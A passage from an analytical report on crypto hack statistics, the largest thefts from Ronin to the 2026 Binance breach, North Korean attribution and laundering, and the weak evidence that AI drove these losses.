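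But thefts are not independent, since one flaw can expose several applications that copied the same code. Bundi found that the variance of monthly counts was 3.27 times what it would be if thefts were independent. Allowing for that raises the standard error from 17 to about 31, and the difference is still four times that. Some of the extra variance probably comes from real changes in the rate over six years, so 31 may be too high.

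The other trackers also show increases, but of different sizes. Global Ledger's count rose from 119 to 224. The security firm Blockaid verified 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as it recorded in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). That implies Blockaid recorded only about 62 incidents in all of 2025, roughly half the 119 that Global Ledger counted in six months. At least some of Blockaid's increase must therefore come from better coverage.

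Beyer counts 59 incidents in 2025 and 15 in the first three months of 2026, which is the same pace. TRM Labs counts 84 in that quarter, a record at the time. Beyer's data come from a site that covers only thefts it considers worth an article, so most of the additional thefts in TRM's broader tally were probably small.

The fall in money stolen is much weaker evidence, because the Bybit theft was larger than the difference between the two half-years. Without it, the 2025 figure would have been about $800 million and losses would have risen.

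If thefts arrive independently, the standard error of total losses is roughly the total multiplied by the square root of the Herfindahl index. When all thefts are the same size, this reduces to the usual square-root rule for counts. The standard error is at least $1.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and at least $400 million for the first half of 2026. The standard error of the difference is about $1.55 billion, more than the $1.33 billion fall, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

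Yearly totals also depend heavily on single large thefts. Beyer's yearly count stayed between 45 and 59 from 2022 to 2025, while losses fell from $2.91 billion in 2022 to $1.28 billion in 2023 and $1.08 billion in 2024, then rose to $2.36 billion in 2025. Without Bybit, 2025 would have had the lowest total of the four years. Someone looking only at the totals could have seen an improvement in 2024 and a crisis in 2025, when the only difference was whether one large theft succeeded.

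### How heavy is the tail?

The error estimate above is too small if the largest possible theft has not happened yet. Statisticians deal with this by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the most common kind, a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α, so a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual error formulas fail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, and the average never settles however much data accumulates.

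*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) estimates a power-law exponent of about 1.33 from 705 crypto exploits. At that value, thefts ten times as large are about a twentieth as common, and fewer than 50 of the 705 incidents account for 80% of the losses.

Bundi fits each type of application separately, with more mixed results. His estimates for lending, trading, yield products and stablecoins (coins designed to hold a fixed price) correspond to exponents between 1.3 and 1.6, which means their tails are no heavier than those of operational losses at banks. For bridges he gets an exponent of about 0.5, which implies an infinite mean, but that estimate rests on 20 large losses and its confidence interval includes finite means. Removing the largest lending loss cuts his measure of tail heaviness for lending by more than half. In every sector, a lognormal distribution,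 which is skewed but always has a finite mean and variance, fits the large losses about as well.

The mean loss cannot really be infinite, since nobody can steal more than a target holds. Without that limit, Bundi's model puts the one-in-a-thousand-year loss for bridges at 673 times all the money in them. When he caps each theft at the holdings of the largest bridge, the figure drops to about a third of the money in bridges. The worst case therefore depends mostly on how much money is exposed, which a forecaster can measure before any theft occurs.

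Research on other computer crime finds similar or heavier tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. With an exponent that low, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7, so the average keeps rising even if nothing about the attackers changes. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites later studies that put the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7.

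The largest events remain the hardest to estimate. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds a power law plausible for losses at single companies, but there are too few catastrophes of $100 billion or more to test whether they follow the same curve, so its argument about them assumes that they do.

The same extrapolation applies to Binance, with the same weakness. With an exponent of 1.33, about 15% of thefts larger than Bybit's would be at least as large as Binance's, and with an exponent of 0.7, over a third would be. The size of the jump from $1.5 billion to $6.3 billion is therefore not strong evidence by itself that attackers have become more capable.

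### Why the trackers disagree

Trackers' tallies for the first half of 2026 range from 182 incidents and $956 million in losses to 344 incidents and $1.32 billion. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they count as a hack.

TRM Labs' figures cover hacks and exploits but leave out phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into handing over access. Global Ledger includes a phishing theft of roughly $282 million from one person's wallet, which accounts for about 80% of the $350 million gap between the two totals. Global Ledger's larger total also makes losses look less concentrated. The largest theft, KelpDAO, is 22% of its total and 30% of TRM Labs'.

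Chainalysis also includes thefts from personal wallets, of which there were 158,000 in 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). Adding these to a few hundred thefts from businesses would produce a count made up almost entirely of personal wallet thefts. Insider fraud causes a similar problem. Bundi includes it and reports that incidents have become less frequent since an early wave of such frauds, while Beyer leaves it out.

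The victim in a crypto loss tally may not be a crypto firm. The largest entry in CertiK's November tally, at $133 million and almost half of the month's losses, is a theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. Thieves made transfers from the bank's own account and then converted the money into crypto. In the same tally, the average loss from a compromised wallet was $18.9 million, about 30 times the average loss from a code exploit. The wallet category is the only one large enough to contain the bank theft, and without the theft the ratio falls to about 12.

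A list's coverage matters as much as its definitions. Bundi's seven lists contained 8,662 raw records, which he reduced to 1,164 separate DeFi incidents by removing duplicates and cases outside his scope. The most complete list included only about 60% of these incidents. In his final sample, half of the incidents appear in just one list.

The incidents that trackers miss are mostly small, so when one theft dominates, trackers agree more closely on total losses than on the number of incidents. For October 2026, two tallies listed 45 and 56 incidents, and CertiK's November figures imply about 96, but total losses were about $6.5 billion in all three.

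Trackers also differ in how they treat stolen funds that are later frozen or returned. Subtracting these funds lowers the third-quarter tally in EconoTimes from $1.28 billion to $878 million, and its increase over the second quarter from 56% to 11%. For October, CertiK's adjustment removes $3.03 billion and leaves $3.47 billion. The gross figure better measures what attackers managed to take from a target, while the net figure is closer to what they earned.

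Published figures also change. CertiK's November total appeared on the same day as $265.8 million in iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026) and as $268.2 million in Rivas's article, which used an updated dashboard. A change that small doesn't matter, but a late discovery or a reclassified theft can substantially change a quarter's total, so a forecaster should save each figure with its release date.

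A rise in coin prices also raises recorded losses, even if thieves take the same number of coins, because Chainalysis values coins in dollars at the time of the theft, according to CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025*. The Binance thieves took about 18,270 bitcoin, worth roughly $1.42 billion that day. At the price of about $61,000 shown by CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) in early December, the same coins would have counted as $1.11 billion. The difference of about $300 million is larger than any single theft in the first half of 2026.

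## How were the largest thefts carried out, and did AI play a part?

A few thefts account for most of the money stolen, so if AI is driving crypto losses, it must have played a part in those few. In six large thefts, from the Ronin bridge in 2022 to Binance in October 2026, thieves took about $9.4 billion. In the five with a known method, they got in through people, suppliers or signing systems rather than a flaw in a contract's code. Some headlines overstate the evidence that they used AI.

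### Ronin, March 2022

Ronin moved money in and out of Axie Infinity, an online game made by Sky Mavis. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers, called validators, and Sky Mavis ran four of them. In November 2021 the game's user organisation, which ran another, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could obtain the five signatures needed.

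On 23 March 2022 thieves took about $625 million, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name). Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. Reporters at The Block traced the break-in to a fake job. A senior engineer went through several interviews, then opened a job offer file that installed spyware.

In April 2022 the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, a name for North Korea's state hackers. By September, US law enforcement had seized about $30 million, just under 5% of the stolen funds. The theft came eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so it shows what these hackers could do without modern AI.

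### Bybit, February 2025

The ether stolen from Bybit was in a cold wallet, and several people had to approve any transfer through a web page run by a supplier, Safe. Investigators found that hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer on 4 February 2025. On 19 February the hackers altered the page so that it behaved differently only for Bybit. Two days later Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet.

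Bybit had several signers, but they all relied on the same page to see what they were signing, so having more than one gave no protection once that page showed false information. The attackers spent at least 17 days preparing, counting from the break-in at Safe.

Within a week of the Bybit theft, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean state hacking operation that targets crypto firms. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion, while OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, gives $1.4 billion. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that other firms had frozen just under 4% of the money and that investigators had lost track of more than a quarter. Investigators did not report any use of AI in the theft.

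### Drift and KelpDAO, April 2026

Drift, a trading platform, traced its loss of $285 million to an operation that had lasted about six months. People posing as a trading firm approached its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025, met them again in person and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Two members of the five-person council that controlled the platform's settings could approve a change that took effect at once. The attackers got members to sign transactions without understanding what they would do, then used those signatures on 1 April to take control of the platform and empty it within minutes.

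TRM Labs and other tracing firms blamed North Korea for the theft. Much of the stolen money was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that its issuer, Circle, can freeze. Circle drew criticism for letting the thieves move it between blockchains for hours.

KelpDAO issues a token to people who deposit ether with it. Its bridge relied on messages carried by another company, LayerZero, and a single verifier decided whether each message was true. On 18 April attackers took over computers that the verifier depended on and used them to feed it false information. The bridge then released tokens worth $292 million against a deposit that was never made. The contract worked as its programmers intended, but the bridge's operators had given one verifier the power to release everything. LayerZero and KelpDAO each blamed the other for that choice.

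LayerZero attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, as did the FBI, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). A committee with emergency powers over Arbitrum, one of the blockchains involved, froze ether worth about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the loss.

TRM Labs inferred from the nature of the attacks that AI had helped the hackers choose their targets and design the exploits in April. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites the company's description of weeks of targeted manipulation, some of it face to face. The face-to-face contact weakens the inference, because AI may have helped the visitors to Drift's conferences prepare, but the deception depended on people who could attend in person and be believed.

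### Bitget, September 2026

The exchange Bitget lost about $388 million in September and accused North Korean hackers. Greig does not report how the thieves got in, so the case is not evidence for or against the use of AI. Bitget's accusation is also weaker evidence of who was responsible than the FBI's attributions, because a company that has lost its customers' money may prefer to blame a foreign state rather than an ordinary gang.

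### Binance, October 2026

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, lost $6.3 billion in the largest crypto theft on record. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, the company suspected a single engineer's laptop. By 3 November it had traced a campaign that began in June. Constantin (2026) gives the timeline in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

In June an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. He had been searching online for an AI coding product, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

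In September they turned to another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted him on a genuine recruitment platform, and he had a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company. The recruiters then asked him to complete a coding test, which he downloaded to his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

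On 20 October the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a credential that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They took 233 million XRP from five hot wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

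The attackers apparently never needed to steal a private key. The signing service held the keys and accepted the attackers' instructions, which bypassed the normal withdrawal process. Binance had treated the June infection as a problem with one computer and replaced that computer, but the information the attackers had gathered about its staff was harder to deal with.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor on 31 October. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea "was responsible". The US Secret Service and Binance also blamed North Korea, which denies it. The FBI published a list of addresses that held the stolen coins, so anyone can check where the money went. The public has much less evidence linking those addresses to North Korea and has to rely largely on the agencies' judgement.

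The account of the break-in comes from Binance itself, which plans to invite outside experts to review it but has set no date. Richard Teng, its co-chief executive, said the attackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces as they went, which leaves reviewers less to find.

### What the blocked $2.85 billion means

Binance reported on 3 November that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, 45% of its estimated $6.34 billion loss, had been "frozen or intercepted". Other parties have stopped the thieves from moving these coins, but Binance has not received them back. Binance warned that the figure could change with further checks and market prices.

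Circle and Tether, which issue dollar-pegged coins, froze over 80% of the blocked funds. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, reports that Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion. Tether froze coins on one blockchain 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle froze its share before the thieves could convert any of it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them.

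Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) separates several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $2.85 billion | Stolen assets that others have frozen or seized |
| $2.35 billion | Other assets still at addresses tied to the theft on 20 November, mainly ether and bitcoin |
| About $32 million | Coins that Arbitrum's committee moved to a protected wallet, which one investigator counts as recovered |
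| $6.5 billion | The limit of a court freezing order that Binance obtained on 18 November |

Even the $32 million may not have reached Binance, because the committee said only a vote of Arbitrum's governing body could release it. Binance announced that it had replaced all the missing assets by 13 November, but it used its own money and insurance funds.

Others blocked a far larger share of the stolen funds than at Ronin or Bybit. This was partly luck in which coins the hot wallets held, and it does not show that the thieves were clumsy. The roughly $3.5 billion that was not blocked is still more than twice the whole Bybit theft.

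### What AI did at Binance

AI enters the Binance story in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

The June infection began with a search for an AI product. This shows that AI tools make good bait for engineers, but a tampered copy of any popular program could have worked.

The misuse of Binance's internal AI tools is better established, because the victim reported it and had access to the systems. It is still unclear how much the tools contributed. They may have done work for the attackers, such as finding a route to the wallet engineers' devices, or they may only have been connected to many systems, in which case an ordinary internal program with the same access would have been as useful. The answer depends on whether the tools could reach anything that the hijacked computer could not. If they could, Binance's adoption of AI opened a new route. Binance has since rebuilt the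 tools, which is consistent with either explanation.

A forecaster should record this as a case of criminals using a victim's own AI tools against it. It provides little evidence on whether AI has made hackers better at breaking in, because the attackers controlled an employee's computer before they used the tools.

The remaining possibility is that the attackers used AI themselves. Constantin reported on 2 November that security experts had told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers may be using AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. The article presents this as the experts' unconfirmed assessment, but its headline states that the hackers "used AI", so a count of AI-enabled thefts based on headlines would include this one.

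In Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Teng lists "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods, but he may have meant only the misuse of Binance's tools. The attackers could have used an AI-generated face on the video call, but a human accomplice would have worked just as well, and the Drift operation shows that such accomplices were available.

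Binance also has an interest in how people understand the theft. A long campaign that used AI is less embarrassing than one credential on one laptop that could lead to $6.3 billion. Both descriptions can be true, and Binance itself disclosed the credential, but its choice of emphasis is not evidence about whether AI was used.

The laundering shows how easily ordinary automation can be mistaken for AI. According to Greig, the tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets in the first few days, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. No human team could do that by hand. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, thought this was probably ordinary automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent. An investigator at Chainalysis described procedures that start the next step when money reaches a wallet, which a conventional program can do.

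The hackers may not have laundered the money themselves. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese launderers. If he is right, even proof that the launderers used AI would not show that the hackers used it to break in.

### Why sophistication is poor proof of AI

Most of the case for AI use in the 2026 thefts rests on how complex and precise they were. How much that should persuade anyone depends on how often the same hackers would have mounted such an attack without AI. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes this exact:

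odds of AI use after seeing a sophisticated attack = odds before × (chance of such an attack with AI ÷ chance of such an attack without AI)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a group used AI in an attack. If 90% of attacks with AI are sophisticated and only 30% of those without it are, seeing a sophisticated attack raises that probability to 75%. If 80% of the group's attacks without AI are sophisticated, the probability rises only to about 53%.

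TraderTraitor looks much more like the second case. In September 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center warned that North Korean schemes were "complex and elaborate" and often deceived people with strong technical skills (IC3's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024)). The theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin that May was carried out in much the same way as the Binance case. According to the *Alert* that Japan's National Police Agency issued jointly with US agencies, the thieves took about 48.2 billion yen, or roughly $300 million. A hacker posing as a recruiter had sent a coding test to an employee of the company that supplied DMM's wallet software.

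These hackers could also have improved without AI, through nearly a decade of practice and the money from earlier thefts. As exchanges strengthen their defences, simple attacks fail more often, so the successful ones will tend to be complicated even if the hackers' skill stays the same.

The inference also causes problems when an analyst uses it to build a dataset. If thieves used AI in two of five sophisticated thefts and two of five crude ones, AI use would be unrelated to sophistication. But an analyst who treats sophistication as the sign of AI would label all five sophisticated thefts as AI-enabled and all five crude ones as not. The data would then appear to show that AI makes thefts more sophisticated, only because of how the analyst labelled them. Adding more thefts labelled the same way would not help.

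Treating a rise in thefts as proof of AI use is circular in the same way. Proof has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on how impressive the attack was. Records from a company that runs AI models would provide it, as Anthropic's did. Code or chat logs on a seized computer might too, though self-destructing tools like those at Binance make such a find less likely.

Another approach is to look for an effect that analysts did not use to apply the label, such as faster preparation. At DMM, the recruiter made contact in late March 2024 and the theft followed in late May, about two months later. At Binance, the recruiter made contact in September 2026 and the theft followed on 29 October, one to two months later. These dates show no clear speed-up, but two cases are weak evidence, and AI might help the group run more approaches at once without shortening any of them. Binance said it had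 stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and the same count for 2024 would help show whether the number had risen.

### The common pattern

The table compares the six cases. Preparation time starts at the earliest known step, which differs from case to case, so the times are not strictly comparable.

| Theft | Loss | What failed | Known preparation | Frozen or recovered | Evidence that the thieves used AI |
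|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | $625 million | One company could produce five of nine signatures | Several interviews, length unclear | About 5% | None |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | All signers relied on one supplier's web page | 17 days | Under 4% | None |
| Drift | $285 million | Two council members could approve a change with no delay | About six months | Unclear | Inferred from the style of attack |
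| KelpDAO | $292 million | One verifier could release the funds | Unclear | About 24% | Inferred from the style of attack |
| Bitget | $388 million | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Binance | $6.3 billion | The signing service accepted orders from a hijacked system | Five months | 45% blocked, almost none returned | Misuse of the victim's AI tools reported; other use inferred |

Ronin, Bybit and Drift all required several approvals, but the attackers had to get past only one company, one web page or a couple of people. An outsider who counted the required signatures would have overestimated how safe the money was. KelpDAO's bridge did not require several approvals.

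The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes a shift from simple hot-wallet thefts to attacks on suppliers. The Bybit theft fits that description, but the Binance thieves went back to hot wallets, so it is safer to say that these hackers use whichever route is available. The attack on Bybit's supplier came in February 2025, when the available AI models were much worse at hacking than those of 2026.

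Some large thefts have exploited flaws in code, but none of these has come close in size to the Bybit or Binance thefts. In August 2021 a thief used a flaw in the contracts of the bridge Poly Network to take about $610 million, nearly as much as the Ronin thieves took, and then returned almost all of it. Wormhole lost more than $300 million to a code exploit in 2022.

Tests of AI on smart contracts therefore reveal little about the largest thefts. The Bybit and Binance thefts depended on skill at choosing a person to deceive, keeping up a false identity for weeks and moving through a company's network unnoticed. AI may well help with all of these, but a forecaster needs separate tests to find out.

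The cases support one part of the rich-target view, because attackers spent months on a few victims with a great deal to lose, as Herley's account of targeted attacks predicts. But they were already doing this at Ronin in 2022, before modern AI could have helped them. Large, carefully prepared thefts from rich crypto targets are therefore normal for this group, and the next one will not by itself show that AI has changed anything.

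## What does North Korea's theft revenue show about attackers' returns?

North Korea's state hackers have robbed crypto firms for nearly a decade, and analysts publish how much they take. These figures alone can't show a forecaster whether AI has raised attackers' returns, because they measure revenue, and returns also depend on costs that nobody outside North Korea can observe.

### What North Korea has taken

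Chainalysis's review of 2025, republished by Asia Times, puts North Korea's thefts that year at $2.02 billion or more, up 51% from 2024, from 74% fewer known attacks. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) puts the Bybit theft at $1.46 billion, which leaves about $560 million for all other thefts.

North Korean hackers stole about $643 million in the first half of 2026 by TRM Labs' count, down from $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, and nearly all of it came from Drift and KelpDAO. The thefts from Bitget and Binance followed, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the 2026 total at $7.4 billion by 30 October. It counts 100 incidents since 2017. Five of them (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) brought in $9.1 billion, and the other 95 averaged about $39 million.

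Suspected North Korean attacks accounted for 15% of hack losses in 2021 and almost 89% in 2026 up to 29 October, according to Chainalysis's own series, posted on X and summarised in 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026). Over the whole period, these attacks accounted for $13.24 billion of the $22.34 billion stolen. The average amount stolen per linked incident rose from about $51 million to $186 million.

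These figures almost certainly include the Binance theft, which happened on the last day of the count, although press reports don't specify whether they do. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, and the known thefts of 2026 before Binance add only about $1 billion, which leaves the total far short of $13.24 billion.

The Binance theft explains most of the change. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM Labs' $7.4 billion, an average of $186 million implies about 40 incidents. The other 39 would average about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's share of the year's losses would fall from 85% to about 44% on TRM Labs' numbers.

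As with crypto thefts in general, the trackers agree better on the money than on the number of attacks:

| Source | Period | Taken by North Korea | Linked incidents | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Times | 2025 | At least $2.02 billion | 74% fewer than in 2024 | 76% of thefts from services |
| *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | 2025 | $2.06 billion | 79 | 60% |
| *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | January to April 2026 | $621 million | 7 | 55% |
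| TRM Labs | First half of 2026 | $643 million | Not given | 66% |
| TRM Labs | 2026 to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Not given | 85% |

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* links 79 incidents to North Korea in 2025 alone, while TRM Labs counts 100 since 2017. A tracker that leaves out small thefts will make the hackers seem to attack rarely and choose large targets. Chainalysis suspects that its 2025 count may cover only the most visible part of their activity. The evidence that the biggest thefts have grown is therefore much stronger than the evidence that attacks have become rarer.

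Even the size of a single theft is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) compares estimates of the Binance theft that range from $5.91 billion to $6.36 billion, a difference larger than the Bitget theft.

North Korea's share of losses can also rise while its revenue falls. Fortune (2023) reported in August that North Korean hackers' proceeds were down about 75% from the year before. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, their share of all losses still rose from 22% in 2022 to 37% in 2023, because other thieves' takings fell by a larger percentage.

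### How analysts decide who did it

All of these figures depend on attribution, the judgement that a particular group carried out a theft. Blockchain analysts follow the money both before and after a theft. An attacker needs some coins beforehand to pay transaction fees, and analysts can look into where those coins came from. In the KelpDAO case, TRM Labs traced part of this money to a Bitcoin wallet belonging to Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker indicted in 2023 for laundering earlier North Korean thefts. More of it came from a theft at the exchange BTCTurk, which TRM Labs also attributes to TraderTraitor.

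After a theft, analysts look for habits and for contact with money from earlier cases. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributed the theft to TraderTraitor based on activity in the first hours. According to 品傳媒, Chainalysis saw the Binance money mix with money from Bitget, and saw many addresses receive exactly one TRX coin before any larger amount. Martin reported that Chainalysis and TRM Labs both declared high confidence within a day.

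These signs are weaker if, as the researcher Michael Barnhart told Greig, TraderTraitor sells its coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The laundering patterns on the blockchain would then identify the launderers, who could in principle work for another thief. When investigators attribute a theft because its funds were mixed with those from an earlier one, any mistake in the earlier attribution carries over. The public evidence for the Bitget attribution is also thinner than for Bybit or Ronin.

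Governments can draw on evidence beyond the blockchain, including victims' logs, seized devices and intelligence, but they publish little of it. The FBI names culprits in public statements, and three weeks after the Ronin theft the US Treasury sanctioned a wallet that had held the stolen money. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how North Korea evaded sanctions until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024. The United States, South Korea, Japan and other countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which relies on what its member governments choose to share. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the team's work includes naming Chinese nationals who help turn stolen coins into cash.

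Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often study the same transactions and share information. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* notes that Chainalysis's total for 2025 matches that of the tracing firm Elliptic, but the Bybit theft makes up over 70% of the total, so any two firms that include it will have similar totals.

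Attribution is strongest for the largest thefts, several of which the FBI has publicly blamed on North Korea. Attribution can still take time. In at least five major exchange hacks, investigators first suspected insiders because the attackers knew so much about the company. Smaller thefts get less attention, so those by North Korea are more likely to stay unattributed, which raises the average amount stolen per incident linked to the country.

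### Why a state is an unusual investor

A stolen dollar may be worth more to North Korea than to an ordinary thief, because the country has few other ways to get foreign currency. The UN Security Council has tightened sanctions since the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea's export revenue had collapsed by 2017. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026) cites a past estimate by the UN panel that crypto theft supplied half of the country's foreign-currency income.

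This changes which attacks are worth trying. Suppose the government would give up $2 worth of domestic labour and materials to get $1 of foreign currency. An operation that costs $2 million and has a 1% chance of success would then break even at a prize of $100 million, while a criminal gang would need $200 million.

Labour is cheap too. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people in North Korea's cyber units, and reports that they work at least 15 hours a day, six days a week. The state selects children who are good at mathematics and science and trains them. The hackers are state employees, so the government does not have to offer them a competitive share of what they steal.

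North Korea's hackers could instead work in remote IT jobs. The country also sends thousands of IT workers to take such jobs under false identities, and US officials told Fortune that some earn as much as $300,000 a year. If a good programmer spends a year on a failed theft, the state may lose that income, which is far more than the cost of the programmer's food and lodging.

The risk of arrest does little to reduce the hackers' expected returns, because North Korea does not hand them over. The people foreign governments have indicted or sanctioned are often brokers in other countries, such as Wu or the two people the US Treasury sanctioned in December 2024 over a laundering company in the United Arab Emirates. If Barnhart is right, the Chinese buyers also take on the risk of the money being frozen once they have paid for it.

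North Korea may therefore attempt thefts that would be unprofitable for any gang that has to pay its members and fears prison. Its success at Binance is poor evidence that the same attack would be profitable for anyone else.

### Laundering as a limit

Chainalysis, in its review in Asia Times, found that laundering typically took about 45 days in the thefts of 2022 to 2025. In the first five days, the money goes through DeFi services and mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns which. Over the next five days, it spreads across blockchains and begins to reach exchanges. Between about day 20 and day 45, Chinese-language brokers, along with exchanges that do not check identities, help turn it into ordinary money.

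Thieves don't always follow this cycle. They converted 86% of the ether stolen from Bybit into bitcoin within a month, but the ether stolen from Drift had not moved when TRM Labs reviewed the case a few weeks after the theft. TRM Labs attributes the Drift theft to a different North Korean group that prefers to wait, and expects the group to take months or years to sell. Four weeks after the Binance theft, launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of the money, according to Reuters' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Over $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains, though Elliptic cautioned that this total may count some money twice.

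Each stage costs the thieves money. Soon after the Binance theft, they swapped $325 million of dollar-pegged coins for ether worth $285 million, according to Chainalysis. They gave up 12% in about 20 minutes to avoid having all of it frozen. They also pay the launderers a fee, and nobody outside the deal knows how large it is.

If *k* is the share of the stolen money that reaches the state, the expected profit on an attempt becomes *pkV* − *c*. Issuers and others blocked 45% of the Binance money, so *k* was at most 55% in that case, before any fees. Treating a published theft total as revenue assumes that *k* is 100%.

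The share of stolen funds that attackers can cash out may shrink as thefts get larger, because launderers can handle only so much at once and will pay less for coins they cannot quickly resell. Chainalysis believes that North Korea attacked less often after Bybit because it was busy laundering. If so, laundering limits how much theft is worthwhile, but the slowdown could have other causes, such as exchanges being more alert. The events of 2026 fit the theory poorly, since the Binance theft came about a month after the Bitget theft, while the Bitget money was still being moved.

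Swapping one coin for another does not seem to be the bottleneck. THORChain, a coin-swapping service, converted most of the ether stolen from Bybit within about a week in 2025. According to TRM Labs, North Korean hackers turned to it as other routes closed. After the FBI asked such services to block the stolen money, THORChain co-founder Chad Barraford argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it shut down. Getting cash may be harder. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that $900 million had flowed in one year into accounts at Binance from a platform that North Korean hackers were using to launder money. The money may not all have been theirs, but the flow suggests that the hackers later robbed an exchange that had been useful to their launderers.

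Thieves who cannot cash out can also wait, as the Binance attackers have done with much of their ether and bitcoin. Waiting exposes them to falling prices and gives investigators time, and it is a problem for a government that needs the money now. Limited laundering capacity therefore delays income and reduces its value, but does not firmly cap how much the hackers can steal.

The final sale is also the hardest part to observe. If a broker pays cash for the coins or takes over the private key, nothing on the ledger shows that a sale took place. Analysts can therefore estimate how much the hackers stole far more accurately than how much North Korea received.

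### From revenue to return

Spread over the whole workforce of 7,000 people, the $2.02 billion stolen in 2025 comes to about $289,000 each, close to what the best-paid IT workers earn. Excluding the Bybit theft, the figure is about $80,000. Most of these workers probably do not steal crypto, so the revenue per thief must be higher, but nobody has published how many do.

A hypothetical case shows how much this matters. A unit steals $300 million in a year, and half of it reaches the state. An outside analyst can see the theft but has to guess how many people worked on it, for how many months, and what a month of each person's time is worth. The last row values that time at $25,000 per person per month, assuming every member could have earned $300,000 a year in a remote job.

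| Staff | Months | Cost per person per month | Total cost | Attacker return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | $5,000 | $600,000 | 24,900% |
| 200 | 6 | $5,000 | $6 million | 2,400% |
| 200 | 12 | $5,000 | $12 million | 1,150% |
| 2,000 | 12 | $5,000 | $120 million | 25% |
| 2,000 | 12 | $25,000 | $600 million | −75% |

The same theft could be an excellent investment or a waste of skilled people. The first row also leaves out failed operations, and a unit that succeeds once in twenty attempts has to pay for all twenty.

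Changes in revenue over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the unit in the third row doubles its thefts to $600 million the next year but needs 800 people to do it. Its return would fall from 1,150% to 525%. If better defences had forced the unit to hire the extra people, the higher total would be a sign that theft was becoming less profitable.

North Korea has kept paying for these operations through years of high and low theft revenue, so its government presumably thinks they are worth more than they cost. This doesn't show whether that margin is growing.

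### What revenue says about AI

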